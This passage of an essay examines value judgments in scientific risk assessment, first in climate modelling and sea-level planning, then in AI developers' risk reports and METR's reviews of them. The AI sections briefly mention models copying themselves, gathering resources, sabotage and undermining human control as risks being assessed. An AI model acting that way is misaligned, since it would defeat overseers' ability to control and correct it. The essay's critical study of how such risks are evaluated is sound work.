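Scientists use sensitivity studies to test how these choices affect their results, either by varying the parameters of one model or by comparing many models. Undorf and colleagues argue that such studies cannot cover every alternative. A model with 20 uncertain parameters and three settings for each has about 3.5 billion combinations. Modellers can train a quick statistical approximation on a smaller number of runs, but they still decide which parameters to include and how far to vary them.

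So a sensitivity study can't guarantee that no value judgment remains, but it can still be useful. The choice of what to vary need not be a moral one, because a modeller may choose parameters for the epistemic reason that they have the largest effect on the result. Tokarska and colleagues' two versions also let a reader see the effect of the doubling, which is far better than a single range with the precaution hidden inside it.

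### Relevant values and actual influence

The study identifies values that are relevant to a choice, but it doesn't show that they influenced the choice or changed the estimate by a particular amount. The 13 examples are illustrations, so they can't be used to judge how common such influence is. To establish that values influenced a choice, researchers would need something like interviews, notes taken while the modellers were deciding, or a comparison of groups who had the same evidence but different values. The tuning case comes closest to providing this kind of evidence, because the modellers recorded both their reasons and the change in sensitivity, but the reasons they gave were epistemic.

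Subjective choices are also not necessarily value judgments. In 2014 the philosopher Margaret Morrison discussed whether making the first implies making the second, and Undorf and colleagues refer to her discussion only in a footnote. An expert who thinks, from long experience, that one temperature record is more reliable than another is making a subjective judgment about what is true, and need not be evaluating any outcome as good or bad. If every use of expert judgment counts as a value judgment, the claim that values are everywhere becomes much less interesting.

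Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, show how much subjective choices can matter in the newer kind of assessment. Both had worked on a major 2020 assessment that combined evidence from physical processes, recent warming and ancient climates. They find that analysts must make subjective decisions about what to count as evidence, which model to use to interpret it, and which prior probabilities to start from.

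Their main example is the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. In the simplest model, the sensitivity follows from how much the Earth cooled and how large a loss of energy (in watts per square metre) caused the cooling. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so

sensitivity ≈ 4 × cooling ÷ energy loss.

The 2020 assessment used a cooling of 5 °C and an energy loss of 8.43, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.4 °C. Another study from the same year used 6.1 °C and 6.8, which gives about 3.6 °C. When Marvel and Webb account for the uncertainty in these figures, the 5% to 95% range is 1.17 to 3.69 °C with the first set of evidence and 2.61 to 4.72 °C with the second. They treat both sets as reasonable for illustration, but warn that the colder reconstruction may overstate the cooling and understate the uncertainty because it relies on a single climate model.

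The choice of interpretive model can also make an estimate look more precise the more the evidence conflicts. Suppose that the ice-age evidence favours one value and recent warming favours another, and that the two overlap only slightly. An analyst who assumes that both measure the same thing and multiplies the probabilities gets a narrow range around the overlap. Marvel and Webb call this the "Twin Peaks" problem. The analyst can avoid it by assuming that the climate responds differently when it is cold, but then she needs a prior for how large the difference is.

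They propose that the organisers of an assessment agree in advance on the interpretive model, or on a list of models with a prior probability for each. Experts would then state their own priors, which would start with equal weight. If an expert was extremely confident in a value that the evidence contradicted, that expert's prior would count for less in the final average. This would make the judgments visible and stop one stubborn expert from dominating, although the organisers would still make some of the most important choices.

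Marvel and Webb give an effect in degrees, which the Climatic Change study lacks. But they measure the effect of choosing different evidence, and they don't claim that moral or social values lie behind the choice. Undorf and colleagues suspect that such values have more opportunity to influence assessments of this newer kind. One team can carry out all the steps for a single purpose, so its members can more easily foresee the consequences of an error.

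### Advice to climate scientists, and a small test of it

Wikman-Svahn, Undorf, Pulkkinen and the climate scientist Frida Bender also organised a workshop that led to a short comment in *Nature Climate Change*, *The value of values in climate science* (Pulkkinen, Undorf et al., 2022). Pulkkinen wrote most of it, and it has eight further authors. It advises climate scientists to become aware of their choices and of whose interests each option serves, and to be open about their value judgments. Research groups should be diverse, because people who all share a value judgment tend not to notice it. Scientists should also engage with those who have a stake in the results. For example, a firm that supplies climate forecasts can ask its customers which errors would hurt them most and choose its methods accordingly. The comment also says that scientists, whatever their values, must not steer their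 research towards a conclusion fixed in advance.

This is sensible advice, but the authors admit that much of it needs adapting to climate science. Scientists can't consult future generations, and the people they can consult may reasonably disagree. Joe Roussos, a co-author, argues in *Managing values in climate science* (2024) that philosophers can't work out the right values by themselves and need to collaborate closely with climate scientists.

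Undorf and colleagues are more doubtful about the existing norms. They name four features of climate modelling that make these hard to apply:

- Decisions are spread among many people, including funders and institutions outside science.
- Many choices are highly technical, and their effect on the final estimate is obscure.
- Models and assessments serve several purposes and very different audiences.
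- Value judgments come in many kinds, of which attitudes to risk are only one.

Even disclosing a value judgment can mislead readers when its effect on the estimate is unknown. If a modeller says that she gave priority to rainfall in poor countries, readers may assume that this raised her estimate of climate sensitivity, when she doesn't know whether it raised the estimate, lowered it or left it unchanged. It is also unclear what a farmer or a minister could contribute to a decision about how to model the freezing of cloud droplets.

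Wikman-Svahn's three co-authors then tried out one norm in practice. In 2020, the philosopher Matthew Brown had proposed that scientists use "moral imagination", which means treating the open choices in their work as real choices, thinking up alternatives, and considering how each would affect other people. He supplied a worksheet for recording the goal of the research, the options, the relevant values, and the stakeholders. In *Values in climate modelling* (2022), Pulkkinen, Undorf and Bender report what happened when Undorf and Bender each filled it in for their own project on how tiny airborne particles affect clouds.

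For the broad goal of understanding climate sensitivity, they easily identified social values. Too low an estimate might lead societies to do too little about climate change, and too high an estimate might lead them to waste resources. For technical goals, such as bringing the model closer to satellite data, they listed mostly epistemic values and named other scientists as the main stakeholders. They also met four practical obstacles: junior researchers often can't change a project's aims, the best option may cost too much, there can be too many options to consider, and there can be too many stakeholders.

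Few social values turned up in the technical work, perhaps because there were few to find or because the worksheet failed to bring them out. The three authors acknowledge both possibilities but take the second seriously enough to propose adding worked examples of social values in technical decisions. They also suggest that scientists check whether their technical goals serve the broader goal, which seems useful whichever explanation is right.

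The worked examples are riskier, since scientists who have just read a list of hidden values may feel obliged to report similar ones, and an empty worksheet would no longer count as evidence that a choice was purely technical. The test also had only two participants, both of whom were already arguing in print that values enter their field. It would be more convincing to recruit modellers who have taken no part in the debate, give the examples to only half of them, and see whether anyone in either group changed a decision about the model.

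## What follows for expert risk assessments, including those of AI

If experts can't avoid value judgments when they assess a risk, somebody has to decide whose values they should use. An engineer who advises a town on its sea wall has no special authority to say how much the residents should pay to avoid a flood. Risk analysts and philosophers disagree about whether she should keep such judgments out of her assessment or make them openly.

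### Should assessors be neutral?

Brian MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends neutrality. He accepts that values determine which risks to study, which remedies to consider and how to rank outcomes. But he thinks assessors should aim only to match reality when they weigh evidence, estimate parameters and choose models. He thinks values belong in a separate decision analysis, where officials list the options, estimate each one's results and state how good or bad those results would be.

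His main complaint is that Rudner's followers treat risk assessment as a yes-or-no test. The Delaney Clause, an American law, once worked that way, since it treated any food additive found to cause cancer as unsafe. The rule became untenable when chemists discovered many more carcinogens in food than expected, some far more potent than others. Regulators now mostly ask how large a risk is and what it would cost to reduce it.

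MacGillivray also thinks the argument requires too much of assessors. The harm from overestimating a flood risk depends on whether the government responds by moving people, building levees or improving its evacuation plans. An assessor who wanted to allow for the harm from error would need a separate estimate for each response. He adds that writers on inductive risk tend to count only the costs of a false alarm to industry, although delays in approving a drug can also harm the patients who need it.

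Kevin Elliott, co-author of the handbook chapter on values in science, disagrees. His 2011 book *Is a Little Pollution Good for You?* concerns the disputed claim that low doses of some toxins are beneficial. He argues that scientists can't always respond to uncertainty by withholding judgment or handing over uninterpreted data, because doing so may leave the public worse off. He thinks they should manage the values in their work by being open about them, choosing ones that reflect society's main ethical priorities, and discussing them with the people affected. MacGillivray cites Elliott's worry that bare probabilities will confuse officials, and replies that officials share the responsibility for understanding uncertainty.

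MacGillivray is right that nobody can estimate how much harm an error would do without knowing how people will use the answer. But his own position leaves room for value judgments. He admits that a full analysis of uncertainty is often too expensive, and says the effort should match the scale of the problem and the value of the information. Whoever decides which uncertainties to spend money on has to consider how much harm a mistake about each could do.

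A second difficulty concerns MacGillivray's answer to Rudner's point about probabilities, which is that uncertainty about a probability collapses into a single probability. Suppose the town's expert thinks the chance of the sea overtopping the wall is either 2% or 20%, and the town's threshold for building is 5%. If she gives the two figures equal weight, she can report 11%, and the town should build. If she gives the lower figure 90% of the weight, she should report 3.8%, and the town should leave the wall alone. She has to supply the weights herself. She can try to choose them for purely factual reasons, as MacGillivray asks, but her evidence may not distinguish between the two sets of weights.

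Vareman and Persson explain why people want to separate risk assessors from risk managers. Citizens have a reason to elect the managers, because they want risk management to serve society's goals. But they also want to keep political views out of the assessment of facts, which is a reason not to elect the assessors. Vareman and Persson conclude that the separation can't deliver everything its supporters hope for, because science and risk assessment both involve values from outside science.

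It could still be worth trying to keep assessors' own values out of risk assessments. Before the work starts, an elected official can tell the assessors how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm, and they can apply that ratio instead of their own. This works for a choice like the drug tester's, but not for the thousands of small technical choices inside a climate model, because nobody knows how those choices affect the answer.

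### Starting from the decision

Wikman-Svahn's practical proposal avoids part of this dispute by changing the order of work he calls "predict then act". In that order, scientists make the best prediction they can, and planners then choose whatever has the highest expected value given that prediction. He argues that this makes selective reporting worse, presumably because planners depend on whatever the scientists decided to include.

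In robust decision making, the planner starts with her own system. She asks how it works and when her plans might fail, looks for policies that do reasonably well across the whole range of futures, and only then asks what scientists know about the futures that would cause trouble. The town's engineer would start from her 5% threshold and ask scientists only whether the chance of a rise above 0.98 metres exceeds it, which is much easier to answer than how much the sea will rise by 2100.

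Wikman-Svahn also recommends that scientists explore the dangerous tail of the distribution, run sensitivity studies, and work directly with the people who use their assessments, so that users don't have to rely on the IPCC alone. Planners may not welcome this change. A 2019 paper he co-wrote, comparing current planning for sea-level rise with the principles of robust decision support, takes its title from the remark "We want to know where the line is".

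He applied the approach with Ryan Sriver, Robert Lempert and Klaus Keller in a 2018 paper, *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*. They studied whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its facilities against extreme floods at their next upgrade. They first looked for the future conditions in which the investment would pass a cost-benefit test, then asked whether sea-level projections and other evidence made those conditions likely enough to justify it. For comparison, they ran a conventional analysis that began by combining the best science into one set of probabilities.

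The two methods led to similar recommendations for the idealised projections tested. The case for the robust method is therefore that it lets officials see which conditions would justify the investment, not that it reliably produces better decisions. Officials can then weigh evidence of differing quality about whether those conditions will occur.

Starting from the decision doesn't remove value judgments either. One common rule in robust decision making is to minimise regret, meaning the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice for the future that actually arrives. Suppose the town can also build a giant wall for 8. The total cost of each choice, with a flood costing 20 as before, would be:

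| Choice | Rise up to 0.98 m | 0.98 to 2 m | 2 to 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wall | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Raise it | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Build a giant wall | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the planners consider only the first two futures, the largest possible regret is 19 for keeping the wall, 1 for raising it and 8 for the giant wall, so they should raise it. If they add the third future, the figures become 19, 13 and 8, and they should build the giant wall. The town would then spend 8 instead of 1 because somebody decided that a rise of more than 2 metres was worth considering. That decision depends partly on how probable such a rise is, and partly on how improbable it would have to be for the town to ignore it. The residents also have to decide what performance is acceptable, for example whether they could live with one flood in a century.

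Wikman-Svahn has worked on both problems. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper on choosing small sets of scenarios, and in 2021 he and Anna Wedin published a scenario method in which participants identify the values at stake. They developed it in workshops on sea-level rise in southern Sweden. Participants said it helped them identify important values and challenged their usual planning practices. These reports are encouraging, but they don't show that the participants went on to make better plans.

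### Extending the argument to AI

None of the publications KTH lists for Wikman-Svahn is about AI risk. The closest are two papers he co-wrote, one on assessing socially disruptive technology (2010) and one on scenarios for future robots in civil protection, such as rescue work (2014). Extending his argument to AI still seems natural, because AI developers now publish risk assessments that experts write under great uncertainty for readers with a lot at stake.

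Rudner's question about the Manhattan Project and the risk of an uncontrollable chain reaction is also a historical link to AI risk assessment. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the Manhattan Project physicists' report with OpenAI's safety discussion of GPT-4, released in 2023. The physicists found that igniting the atmosphere was very unlikely but called further work highly desirable. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed. Both projects went ahead. In the passages Häggström quotes, neither the physicists nor OpenAI specified how small the remaining doubt had to be.

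Developers' assessments have become far longer since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. It covers possible catastrophes from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Choosing to assess these harms rather than others, such as job losses or false information, is a value judgment that even the value-free ideal allows. The choice matters mainly because a reader may take a "low" rating for three kinds of catastrophe to mean that the product's overall risk is low.

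Assessors then have to choose tests that bear on the harm. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, proposes that an evaluation should reach a minimum level of informational value and be closely tied to the risk in question, for example by testing abilities that an attacker would need. Whether a test is relevant in this sense is a factual question, but deciding how much information is enough to justify relying on it is closer to the kind of value judgment Rudner described.

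### When is the evidence good enough to call a risk "low"?

Suppose testers give a model 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and it produces none. If the model gave harmful answers to 1% of such prompts, this result would occur only about 0.5% of the time, so the test is strong evidence against a rate that high. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, the same result would occur about 95% of the time. At that rate, a model that received a million such prompts a day would give about 100 harmful answers daily. Whether the testers may call the risk low depends on how much harm those answers would do, which is far less for rude jokes than for working instructions for a weapon.

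*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a clean result with a single observed failure over the same number of prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the failure, but below a certain rate the failure provides more. The paper gives a formula that a laboratory can use before running the test to work out what it will be entitled to claim.

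All this assumes that the prompts resemble what users will ask. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that such generalisations can't guarantee future behaviour, and that confidence in them depends on how well the tests cover real conditions. Its examples include the argument that a new model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as older models that people have used safely. Anyone who makes this argument also accepts whatever standard people applied to the older models, and that standard may be too lax for a more capable model.

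Anthropic's rating for misalignment is a real case where the evidence allowed more than one rating. The company raised it from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), but said that the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It may have chosen the higher rating because it thought "low" was more accurate, or because it thought underrating the risk would be a worse mistake than overrating it. Only the second reason would be a value judgment about consequences.

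The evaluation group METR then reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the "low" rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

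The two findings can both be true because they concern different questions. A best guess is the answer judged most probable, whereas a standard for ruling something out sets how improbable the alternative must be before people may disregard it.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is low and a 10% chance that it is much higher. Her best guess is "low", however bad an error would be. But whether she can rule out the higher risk depends on the consequences of being wrong. If wrongly disregarding it would be four times as bad as taking needless precautions, the threshold formula requires 80% confidence that the risk is low, so she can rule out the higher risk. If it would be 99 times as bad, the formula requires 99% confidence, so she can't.

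Jurkovic and colleagues may not have reasoned this way. "Confidently" could refer to a standard of evidence they would apply to any subject, and much of the disagreement may be about the quality of the report's arguments. But readers judging whether the evidence is good enough to release a model need some view of how bad a mistake would be, and reviewers could help by stating the view they used.

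METR had reached a similar pair of conclusions in May about an earlier report. METR (2026) agreed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. But it found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. Later test results and the lack of public reports of such automation persuaded it to agree. Some of its criticisms had nothing to do with values, such as its objection that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

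A third review shows why a low risk doesn't settle every practical question. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true, because a useful warning comes before the danger is high. How early it should come depends on how many false alarms people will accept to get more time to prepare.

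### Describing what remains unknown

Assessors also have to put the remaining doubt into words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The August report uses phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" for some of its claims. One reader may find "not fully negligible" reassuring, while another may take it to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and be alarmed. The IPCC's probability ranges reduce this problem, though "at most 10%" still hides differences that matter when the harm is extreme.

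Redactions are an unusually clear case of Wikman-Svahn's problem of choosing among true statements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers.

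That is a non-epistemic reason for leaving out evidence, and possibly a good one, although it also suits the company's commercial interests. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether they would have read it the same way.

### Who sets the threshold?

Critics of thresholds of evidence that depend on value judgments can reasonably worry that these let people choose the answer they want and present it as a finding about risk. A developer who thinks delay would do great harm could decide that modest evidence of safety is enough. An opponent who thinks an error would end civilisation could set a standard that no test would meet.

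Opinions about acceptable risk vary widely. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development. Häggström's own limit is far below his estimate of the current risk, which is in double-digit percentages. He points out that a limit meant for AI development as a whole would be dangerous if developers applied it separately to every release. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly less than half.

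One reply is that assessors can fix and publish their thresholds before they see the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares AI testing with early drug trials, when people took the lack of observed harm in small studies as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to the requirement that trials be large enough and registered in advance. A developer that had to say beforehand which result would stop a release could not relax that threshold after a disappointing test.

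This would prevent the most obvious abuse, but somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a developer could publish a lax one. There is a good case for giving the decision to a public authority, since the developer gains from a release while many other people bear the risk. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small, and should not proceed without democratic consent.

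Published thresholds also change. Anthropic's August report lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Banning changes would be unwise, because a company may learn that an old threshold measured the wrong thing. But the company could report results against both the old and new thresholds for a time, to show whether the change altered the verdict.

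In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for firm standards, because it has no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists don't have to trust the evaluators' judgment calls. A regulator and a developer who disagreed about how serious an error would be could then apply different thresholds to the same evidence.
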